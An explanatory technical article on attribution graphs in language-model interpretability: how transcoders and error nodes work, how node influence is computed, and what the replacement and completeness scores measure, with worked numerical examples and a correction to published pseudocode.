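# Replacement and completeness scores for attribution graphs

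## What is an attribution graph, and why is part of it unexplained?

An attribution graph maps how a language model arrived at a particular next token. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and the model's likely outputs. Its edges measure how strongly each node raised or lowered the values of later ones. The graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms a person can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) and tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The core logic came from earlier work by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda.

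Nearly every attribution graph leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. The concepts in the graph come from an approximation of the model, and whatever the approximation misses goes into the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no traceable causes of their own. The replacement score and the completeness score measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes.

### Inside a transformer

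Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. From there on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

A layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix of weights to get a long list of numbers (the neurons), puts each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for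 every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out that neurons often have non-zero activations, which makes it hard to tell when one is "on". Their paper, *circuit-tracer*, describes an open-source library for making attribution graphs.

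### Transcoders

A transcoder is a way around this. It is a separate network that researchers train, with the language model itself held fixed, to imitate an MLP: given the same input vector $x$, it should produce the same output vector $y$. The difference is in the middle. A transcoder has far more units than the MLP has neurons, and its training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. These units are the features. In symbols,

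$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec},$$

where $a$ is the list of feature activations, $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output, and $f$ is a function that zeroes most of the list. (One common choice, JumpReLU, leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.) So each feature has an encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that switches it on, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

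The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used on the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens its decoder vector promotes. They hope that each feature stands for one concept, and often it roughly does.

The simplest arrangement is one transcoder per layer, whose features write only to the output of their own layer's MLP. This is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a different decoder vector for each. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from every layer up to $\ell$:

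$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features, but it gives shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, all of these collapsed into features at layer 1.

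The imitation is never perfect. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The error also varies a lot with depth. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed 10 active features in every layer, the CLT failed to capture 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allowing more active features shrinks the error but leaves more features for a person to read.

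### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Researchers build a replacement model by replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer model on text where the original predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting tokens. The best replacement model had the same top prediction as the original in 50% of cases.

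The replacement model agrees with the original only half the time. That is impressive for such a drastic swap, but it makes the replacement model a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. Each layer's reconstruction is a little off, so the next layer gets a slightly wrong input, of a kind that was not in the transcoder's training data, and the errors compound.

So for each prompt they build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record what every MLP produced at every token position. Then they subtract the transcoders' reconstruction from it and add the difference back in as a constant:

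$$\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer. Both depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, so freezing them makes everything between one feature and the next linear. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

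Freezing attention is a modelling choice. The graph accounts for the information that attention carried from one position to another, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to the source position, which on some prompts is the interesting part.

The local replacement model adds the errors back and freezes the nonlinearities, so its activations and logits exactly match the original model's on this one prompt. The stored constants would be wrong on any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

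### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a picture of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- Token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt.
- Features, one for each feature that is active at a given token position. A feature active at three positions gives three nodes.
- Errors, one for each layer and token position, holding the constant $\epsilon$ from above.
- Output logits, for the most probable next tokens. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten most probable, or however many make up 95% of the probability if that is fewer.

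Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and logits. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times a linear weight. For PLTs, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) spells out, that weight is a product of three things: the decoder vector of $s$, a matrix $J$, and the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J$ sums up every route by which a vector can travel from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads, either staying in the residual stream or passing through frozen attention heads. For a CLT, the weight is a sum of such products, one for each layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. An embedding or an error has no activation to multiply by, so its own vector takes the place of the scaled decoder vector.

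Because everything in between is linear, the edges into a feature add up. If $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its threshold applies, then

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the transcoder or the model has bias terms. For example, suppose a token embedding contributes 3, two earlier features contribute 2 and −1, and an error node contributes 1. The input is 5. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active with value 5, and the four edges fully account for that value, with one unit coming from the error node.

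### What a graph is for

*Circuit Tracing* uses a fictional organisation as its running example. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The paper traces back from that output and groups features with similar meanings into boxes, such as three different features that are all active on the word "Digital".

They found three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" feed features that promote an output starting with D, features for "Analytics" feed features that promote an A in the middle, and features for "Group" feed features that promote a final G. These output-promoting features feed a "say DAG" feature and the logit. Other features, active when the text is in the middle of an acronym, also raise the logit. The word "National" has almost no influence, although the N in the prompt comes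 from it. The authors suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis. This one was tested on the original model by flipping the sign of a group of features and watching what changed downstream. Suppressing the features for each word did suppress the matching letter features.

Real attribution graphs are less tidy than the boxes. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it, and the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

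### Where the trace stops

A reader who follows edges backwards from "DAG" eventually reaches nodes with no incoming edges, which are either token embeddings or error nodes. Token embeddings come directly from the prompt, so they need no further explanation, but what leads to an error node is unknown.

In the original model, the neurons computed that missing piece of the MLP's output from the residual stream, like the rest of the output. The local replacement model has no mechanism for producing it, so researchers calculate the error by subtraction and add it in. The error node has outgoing edges, since later features read whatever is in the residual stream, but it has no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". The node also has no label, because the error is a different vector on every prompt and there is no collection of texts to characterise it.

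This is also why the local replacement model matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. If a transcoder's features never activated, its reconstruction would be zero and the error would be the entire output of every MLP. The local replacement model would still reproduce the original's logits perfectly, but the graph would contain only tokens, errors and logits, with no features.

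Real graphs can come close to this. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph shows the features behind the refusal, but what activated them can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since the prompt is far from typical text and the CLT probably handles it poorly. But the problem is not confined to odd prompts. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reports that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they block the tracing of important circuits.

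### The two scores

So a reader of an attribution graph needs to know how much of it rests on errors. The reconstruction error of the transcoders is only a rough guide, because what matters is whether the missing part affected this particular output. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. (It also had the most active features, which is how they explain it.)

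In their March 2025 paper, Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores, both from 0 to 1, for how much of an attribution graph is explained. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output, traced back along all paths, that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Both scores calculate a node's influence by adding up the strength of every path from it to the output.

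The errors come from replacing the MLPs with transcoders, and they are why a score falls below 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from the MLP neurons instead. With all the neurons kept, the graph has no errors and its replacement score is 1.0, but its nodes are neurons, which are hard to interpret.

The scores spread beyond Anthropic along with the tools for making graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, and Anthropic released it on 29 May 2025, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It works with both PLTs and CLTs, and its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anyone can also use it without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, where users had made over 7,000 graphs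 by the time of the joint review. In that review, Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement score to compare transcoder designs on GPT-2. By 2026 other researchers were reporting both scores for graphs quite different from the original ones. For example, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports them for graphs that cover conversations of up to six turns.

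## How is a node's influence on the output computed?

Both scores depend on each node's influence, the combined strength of all its paths to the output. The weight of a node's direct edge to the output token won't do, because a token early in the prompt can have no such edge and still be the main reason for the answer. (By switching features off, Ameisen and colleagues also checked that influence predicts the effect on the output better than the direct edge does.)

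A graph with seven nodes is enough to show the whole calculation. It has one prompt token E, two features F1 and F2, three error nodes X1, X2 and X3, and one output token T, to which the model gives probability 1. The edges are:

- F1 receives +3 from E and −1 from X1.
- F2 receives +4 from F1, +2 from E and −2 from X2.
- T receives +6 from F2, −2 from F1 and +2 from X3.

Adding up each node's incoming edges gives an input of 2 for F1, 4 for F2 and 6 for T.

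### Turning edge weights into shares

The algorithm starts by dropping the minus signs. Then it divides each incoming edge of a node by the total of that node's incoming edges, so that every edge becomes a share. F1 receives 3 and 1, which total 4, so E has a share of 0.75 and X1 a share of 0.25. In symbols, the entry of the normalized matrix $A$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|},$$

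where the arrows mark the raw edge weights. Each row of $A$ belongs to a target and each column to a source.

| Target | Total of absolute weights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | E 0.75, X1 0.25 |
| F2 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | F1 0.5, E 0.25, X2 0.25 |
| T | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 | F2 0.6, F1 0.2, X3 0.2 |

Every row in the table sums to 1. The rows for E and the error nodes are all zeros, since nothing leads into them.

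Taking absolute values makes influence a measure of how much a node matters, whether its effect is positive or negative. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses nearly the same mathematics to trace a model's written reasoning back to its prompt, but sets negative weights to zero.

The division is there because the scale of a feature's activation is partly a matter of convention, so raw edge weights can't sensibly be multiplied along a path. Suppose someone doubles a feature's encoder vector, bias and threshold, and halves its decoder vectors. The transcoder's output doesn't change, but the feature's activation doubles, and so do all its incoming edges. Its outgoing edges stay the same because the doubled activation and the halved decoder cancel. The product of raw weights along a path through this feature would therefore double,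 while each incoming edge's share of the total would stay the same.

### Adding up the paths

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from E through F1 and F2 to T has strength 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.225.

Matrix multiplication adds up path strengths without listing the paths. The entry of $A^2$ in row T and column E is

$$(A^2)_{TE} = \sum_m A_{Tm}A_{mE} = 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.3,$$

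which is the strength of the two-step path through F1 plus that of the two-step path through F2. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, compare this to the chain rule in calculus: the effect of one variable on another through several intermediate variables is a sum with one product for each of them. In the same way, $A^3$ holds the three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

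$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $B_{ts}$ is the combined strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$.

The infinite sum converges because only finitely many of its terms are nonzero. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can revisit a node. With $L$ layers of features, the longest possible path goes from a token through one feature in every layer to an output, which takes $L + 1$ steps. In the small graph that is three steps, so $A^4$ and every higher power are zero.

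The closed form follows from this. If $A^{k+1} = 0$, then

$$(I - A)(I + A + \cdots + A^k) = I - A^{k+1} = I,$$

so the bracket with the powers in it is the inverse of $I - A$. Subtracting $I$ removes the paths of length zero, from each node to itself. Liu and colleagues state the formula for a matrix whose norm is below 1, which is the usual condition for such a series to converge. Rows that sum to 1 give a norm of exactly 1 when the norm is the largest row sum, so a normalized attribution graph doesn't meet the condition by that measure. It doesn't have to, because the sum is finite. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy transcoder with eight layers, confirms this numerically: in a graph of 306 active features, the eighth power of $A$ is exactly zero.

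Row T of each power gives the contributions to T by path length:

| Node | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| X1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| X3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

E has more influence than F1, although F1 has a direct edge to T and E does not. This is because E also acts through F2 on paths that don't pass through F1, and those paths contribute 0.15 to E's influence.

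Real graphs usually have several output tokens. The algorithm takes the row of $B$ for each one, multiplies it by the probability $p_t$ that the model gives to that token, and adds the rows together:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_t p_t\, B_{ts}.$$

Suppose the model gave T a probability of 0.8 and gave the other 0.2 to a token U, which receives +3 from F1 and +1 from X3. The combined strength of the paths from F1 to U is 0.75, so F1's influence would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. An unlikely token adds little to a node's influence because its paths are weighted by its probability. If the graph leaves out the least likely tokens, as graphs from the circuit-tracer library do, these weights sum to a little less than 1, which slightly lowers every node's influence.

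### The same number as a random walk

Because the shares in each row are non-negative and sum to 1, they can also serve as probabilities for a random walk backward through the graph. The walk starts at an output token, picked according to the model's probabilities, and steps back to one of its inputs with a probability equal to that input's share. It repeats this step from each node it reaches until it arrives at a prompt token or an error node, which have no inputs.

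If a thousand such walks start at T on the small graph, then on average 600 step back to F2, 200 to F1, and 200 to X3, where they stop. Of the 600 at F2, 300 go on to F1, 150 stop at E, and 150 stop at X2. F1 therefore receives 500 walks in total, of which 375 go to E and 125 to X1. E receives 525 in total. Dividing each node's average total by 1,000 gives its influence in the table.

In general, the probability that the walk is at node $s$ after $k$ steps is the sum of $p_t (A^k)_{ts}$ over the output tokens $t$. Summing this over all $k \geq 1$ gives the expected number of visits to $s$, which is the formula for influence. Subtracting $I$ in the closed form excludes the starting position from the count.

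Since the graph has no cycles, a walk visits a node at most once. A node's influence, the expected number of visits, is therefore the probability that a walk passes through it, and cannot be greater than 1. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of those nodes sum to 1 when the output probabilities do (here 0.525 + 0.125 + 0.15 + 0.2). A walk can pass through many features before it ends, so adding their influences brings the total above 1. In the small graph, the total over all six nodes is 2.1, which is the average number of steps in a walk, or the graph's mean path length.

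Walker and Ewetz rely on the same property. Their nodes are pieces of the prompt and of the model's earlier output. Because there are no error nodes, the walks can only end in the prompt, and the prompt's scores always sum to 1. In an attribution graph, some walks end at error nodes instead.

*Indirect Influences, Links Ranking, and Deconstruction of Networks* (2018) proves a related result in network analysis for a different measure of influence. When each link and node is active with a given probability, one node's influence on another is the expected number of active paths between them. The entries of $B$ can be read the same way if each edge is active independently with a probability equal to its share. The walk is easier to picture because it follows one path at a time.

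The walk is only a way to calculate influence. The model itself computes forwards, with all its features contributing at once and nothing chosen at random.

### Computing it for a real graph

An attribution graph has too many paths to list one by one. If a model had ten active features in each of 17 layers, and each feature had an edge to every feature in the next layer, there would be $10^{17}$ paths through all the layers. The matrix methods avoid listing them by merging all the paths that meet at a node.

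Ameisen and colleagues invert $I - A$ in their pseudocode, which gives the influence of every node on every other. The scores only need influence on the outputs, which takes less computation to find. If $w$ is the row vector of output probabilities, we can compute $wA$, multiply repeatedly by $A$ until the result is zero, and add up the products. For the small graph, the successive products are the columns of the table above, and the fourth is zero.

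By default, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues allows up to 7,500 feature nodes in a graph. Inverting a matrix of that size takes on the order of $7{,}500^3$, or about $4 \times 10^{11}$, operations. Multiplying the matrix by a vector takes about $6 \times 10^7$, and a model with 36 layers needs at most 37 of these multiplications, so computing the whole sum takes around 200 times fewer operations than the inversion.

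Finding the edges is usually the slow part. Finding one node's incoming edges takes a backward pass through the model, and a long prompt can have too many active features to do this for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph incrementally. They start at the outputs, use the influence calculated so far to pick the most influential features, find the incoming edges of those features, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes.

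*DifFRACT* (2026) uses a similar procedure to build attribution graphs for image generators such as FLUX.1. A complete graph for one feature in a late layer would take roughly 10,000 backward passes or more, so the procedure instead expands 50 features at a time and stops at 1,000. Even so, one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU, including the time to test it against the original model.

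Leaving some features' inputs unexplored changes the influences, because a random walk has to stop when it reaches a feature with no known inputs. If nobody had found F1's inputs in the small graph, half of all the walks would end at F1, and E's influence would fall from 0.525 to 0.15. Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors while they build a graph. *DifFRACT* replaces unexplored nodes with "truncation-error" nodes, which are separate from the ordinary error nodes. Many truncation errors mean that the budget was too small, whereas many ordinary errors mean that the transcoders are missing something.

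### What the shares leave out

A share doesn't depend on the size of the total. If F1 had received +0.3 from E and −0.1 from X1, its row in $A$ would be the same as before. The scale of a feature is partly a convention, but its input can still be measured against the feature's threshold, which the normalized matrix omits.

F2's input is 4, of which E supplies 2 directly. If that edge were cut, the input would fall to 2. With a threshold of 1, F2 would stay active at half its former value, and its contribution to T would fall from 6 to 3. With a threshold of 3.9, F2 would switch off and contribute nothing. The matrix $A$ is the same in both cases, including E's direct share of F2, which is 0.25. Influence therefore doesn't depend on whether a feature was only just active or would hardly be affected by a small change.

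A feature's activation still affects its influence, because its outgoing edge weights are proportional to its activation. A feature that is barely active compared with its usual range therefore tends to supply a small share of the input to the nodes it feeds. Normalization removes the size of each node's total input, so a quarter of a tiny input counts the same as a quarter of a huge one if the two targets have the same influence. *DifFRACT* instead multiplies the raw absolute edge weight by the target's influence when it ranks features to decide which to expand next, so edges into nodes with large inputs get more weight.

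The shares also leave out the constants that bias terms add to a feature's input. If a feature receives 5 from constants and 1 from a token embedding, with no other inputs, the embedding's share is 1, as though it explained the whole input. In its own graphs, *DifFRACT* combines these constants into a single term for each target and leaves that term out of the edges. It also points out that the transcoder's decoder bias could go into the error nodes instead, since the inputs would still add up correctly. But this choice affects influence, because it changes the weights of the error edges and therefore every share in the rows where those edges appear.

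### An error in the published pseudocode

Anyone who implements this from the pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* will run into a mistake. In prose, the method uses the rows of $B$ that belong to the output tokens, as above. The pseudocode builds $A$ in line with that: a comment states that `A[j, i]` is the weight from `i` to `j`, and the code makes each row sum to 1. But then it calculates influence as

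`matrix_multiply(B, logit_weights)`

where `logit_weights` is a list with the probability of each output token and a zero for every other node. This multiplies each row of $B$ by the list, so it picks out the *columns* that belong to the output tokens. A column of $B$ holds the influence that its node has on others, and output tokens have no outgoing edges. Those columns contain only zeros.

On the small graph, the printed line gives every node an influence of 0. The step that prunes nodes then divides by the sum of the influences, which gives 0/0. The same line appears in the step that prunes edges, where the failure is harder to notice. That step resets the influence of the output tokens to their probabilities, so only edges that point directly at an output score above zero. In the small graph, those are the three edges into T, and pruning removes everything behind them. Presumably Ameisen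 and colleagues ran different code.

The fix is to multiply from the other side, `matrix_multiply(logit_weights, B)`, which combines the rows of $B$. Other descriptions of the calculation are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues, who also put targets in rows, read the influences on a target from its row of $B$, and Walker and Ewetz add up the rows of the outputs. *DifFRACT* reads a column instead, which is correct because it puts targets in columns and makes each column sum to 1.

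Switching to that convention only halfway gives the wrong influence scores. If a programmer swaps the rows and columns of the raw weights but still makes each row sum to 1, the shares describe where a node's output goes instead of where its input comes from. The printed line still runs without an error, but on the small graph it gives every node, including error nodes, an influence of 1, because every path forward from any node ends at T.

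## What does the replacement score measure?

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, so

$$R = \frac{\text{influence of all tokens}}{\text{influence of all tokens} + \text{influence of all error nodes}}.$$

In the seven-node graph, the token E has an influence of 0.525, and the three error nodes have 0.125, 0.15 and 0.2, which add up to 0.475. The replacement score is therefore 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.475) = 0.525.

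The denominator is 1 here because the model gives T a probability of 1. Suppose instead that T had a probability of 0.8 and the graph left out every other output token. All the influences would be multiplied by 0.8, but dividing by 0.8 would cancel this, and R would still be 0.525. If the graph also included the token U from the earlier example, with its probability of 0.2, the score would be the average of the two tokens' separate scores, weighted by probability: 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.5625 = 0.5325.

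The replacement score is meant to measure how well features explain the output, but its formula has no term for features. This is because one path can pass through several features, so their influences can add up to more than 1, whereas each path has exactly one starting point.

### Where a path starts

Most papers describe the replacement score by the kinds of nodes that paths pass through. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, describes it as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that "proceed entirely through feature nodes".

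Taken literally, this fraction would be 1 for every complete graph, because error nodes have no incoming edges and a path from a token can't pass through one. Influence that starts at error nodes lowers the score. Hanna and colleagues describe this more accurately when they warn about graphs in which much of the flow "originates from" error nodes.

The usual wording makes more sense for a subgraph that contains only some of the features. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) sort features into labelled groups and define replacement as the fraction of influence from tokens to logits that flows through the grouped features. Ungrouped features do have inputs, so paths from tokens can pass through them, and those paths don't count toward the score.

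Some of the paths that count pass through no features. A frozen attention head can copy a token's embedding directly to the last position, where it raises or lowers a logit. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when World War II ended and picks "(B) 1945" from three options. The graph for the answer "B" includes a direct pathway between the "B" in the prompt and the output. All the influence on that pathway counts towards R, but the graph doesn't explain how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues believe that attention was responsible for that step, and the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

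Because of these direct paths, R can be above zero even if the transcoders are useless. If no feature ever activated, a logit might receive 1 from token embeddings and 9 from error nodes, which gives a score of 0.1.

### The probability that a walk ends at a token

The replacement score R is the probability that the random walk from the previous section ends at a token. On the small graph, 525 of 1,000 walks end at a token.

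We can also find this probability without computing influence. Let $r(n)$ be the probability that a walk starting at node $n$ ends at a token. It is 1 for a token and 0 for an error node. For any other node, it is the average of the values of its inputs, weighted by their shares:

$$r(n) = \sum_s A_{ns}\, r(s).$$

Working forwards from the prompt, we get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 for F1, then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 for F2. For T, we get 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.525, which is the replacement score.

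This version scores each feature separately. A low score means that most of what activated the feature can't be traced. In the malware example, where error nodes dominate the scrambled tokens, the features behind the refusal would presumably have low scores.

Looking at where the walks stop at error nodes shows which parts of the graph lower R:

| Node | Chance that a walk reaches it | Share of its inputs from errors | Chance of stopping at its error |
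|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to 0.475, which is $1 - R$. An error lowers R a lot if it supplies a large share of a node's inputs and many walks reach that node. Every walk starts at an output, so an error that feeds directly into an output affects all of them. X3 supplies 0.2 of T's inputs, so R could not exceed 0.8 even if F1 and F2 had no errors. If only F1 had no error, R would rise to 0.65.

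### Why long paths lower the score

Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through some features to the output, and every node after the token gets a share $e$ of its inputs from errors. A walk continues along the chain with probability $1 - e$ at each step, so after $k$ steps

$$R = (1 - e)^k.$$

| Share from errors | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
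| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With $e = 0.2$, features or tokens account for four fifths of every node's inputs, but a four-step chain scores only 0.41. Ameisen and colleagues say that the replacement score "rewards complete explanations", whereas the completeness score gives partial credit for each node. A high R requires that a feature be mostly explained by earlier features, and that those features also be explained, and so on back to the prompt.

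This is one reason to prefer CLTs. A model often amplifies a concept by writing it again in several layers, and a CLT can merge these repetitions into one feature. If every node in the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph got 0.2 of its inputs from errors, the chain would score 0.21. For a capital-city analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. With $e = 0.2$ in both cases, the formula gives an R of about 0.44 for the PLTs and 0.60 for the CLT. This is a rough illustration, since the error share varies from node to node in a real graph, but it shows that a CLT can score much higher without having smaller errors at each node.

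Ameisen and colleagues also describe a risk of "chain-breaking". If the transcoders have no feature for one link in an amplification chain, the signal arrives at the next link from an error node, and the trace stops. In the formula for a single chain, this is like setting $e$ to 1 at one step, which makes R zero however good the other steps are.

We can also split R by path length. On the small graph, E's influence of 0.525 consists of 0.3 from two-step paths and 0.225 from three-step paths. Ameisen and colleagues plot running totals over path length to compare CLTs, PLTs and neurons. They divide each total by R, so every curve ends at 1 and the curves compare the lengths of the explained paths regardless of how much is explained.

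### How often the replacement model predicts the same token

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched that model's top prediction on 50% of prompts. This match rate is calculated differently from the replacement score, so it is not equivalent to a replacement score of 0.5.

The match rate comes from the full replacement model, which runs without its errors added back, so they compound from layer to layer. Attention runs as usual, so an error can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error can severely degrade the result.

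They call the scores they compute from graphs "softer". R comes from the local replacement model, in which every layer gets the correct input and the attention patterns are those of the original run. An error lowers R in proportion to its influence, but it can't cause further errors in later layers. The score falls along a chain because shares are multiplied together, whereas in the match test the activations themselves drift away from the original ones.

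The match rate is also the fraction of prompts on which the top predictions match, so each prompt either counts or doesn't, while R on a single prompt can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.35 and its second choice 0.33, a small error can swap them, even though the graph may explain nearly everything that led to both. On a prompt where the model is almost certain, large errors may leave the top prediction unchanged. The test left out the prompts on which the original model was most confident, so the match rate is probably lower than it would be on ordinary text.

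### Reconstruction error

The same CLT has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but R can't be calculated by subtracting this from 1. Reconstruction error is an average over many tokens and all layers, and it measures the size of the missing part of each MLP output, whether or not anything later in the model uses it. If no active feature reads an error vector's direction and the vector doesn't affect the logits, its edges have weight zero and it leaves R unchanged. A much smaller error vector can change R a lot if it lines up with the encoder of an influential feature.

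Researchers also usually calculate reconstruction error from squared lengths, whereas edge weights are proportional to length. If the 11.5% is a ratio of squared lengths, the missing vector is typically about a third as long as the MLP output ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$). A small reconstruction error can therefore still supply a large share of a node's inputs, and this effect compounds along a path.

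*Turn-Averaged SAEs* has an example in which reconstruction error and the replacement score rank designs differently. It compares designs of sparse autoencoders, which are like transcoders except that they reconstruct the same activations they take as input. A "nested" design had a slightly higher reconstruction error per token than a standard one (0.167 against 0.162), but it had the highest replacement and completeness scores on 300 conversations held out for testing, whether they had two, four or six turns.

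### Deleting the error nodes

If all the edges are positive and no feature falls below its threshold, a replacement score of 0.525 means that 52.5% of the output would remain without the error nodes. Otherwise, the remaining percentage can differ.

If the small graph has the same weights but no minus signs, F1 has an input of 4, F2 has 8 and T has 10, and R is still 0.525. Deleting X1 lowers F1's input to 3, 75% of its original value, so F1's outgoing edges also shrink to 75%. F2 now receives 3 from F1 and 2 from E, or 5 out of 8 (62.5%). T receives 3.75 from F2 and 1.5 from F1, or 5.25 out of 10 (52.5%). These percentages equal the values of $r$ above because both calculations pass the same proportions forward.

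If F1 had a threshold of 3.5, however, the same deletion would switch it off. F2 would receive only the 2 from E, a quarter of its former input. T would receive 1.5, only 15% of its former input, although R would still be 0.525.

With the original signs restored, X1 and X2 reduce the inputs to F1 and F2, so deleting them raises F1's input from 2 to 3 and F2's from 4 to 8. T loses the 2 it received from X3, but its input still rises from 6 to 9. The output after the deletion is 150% of its original value, and R is still 0.525.

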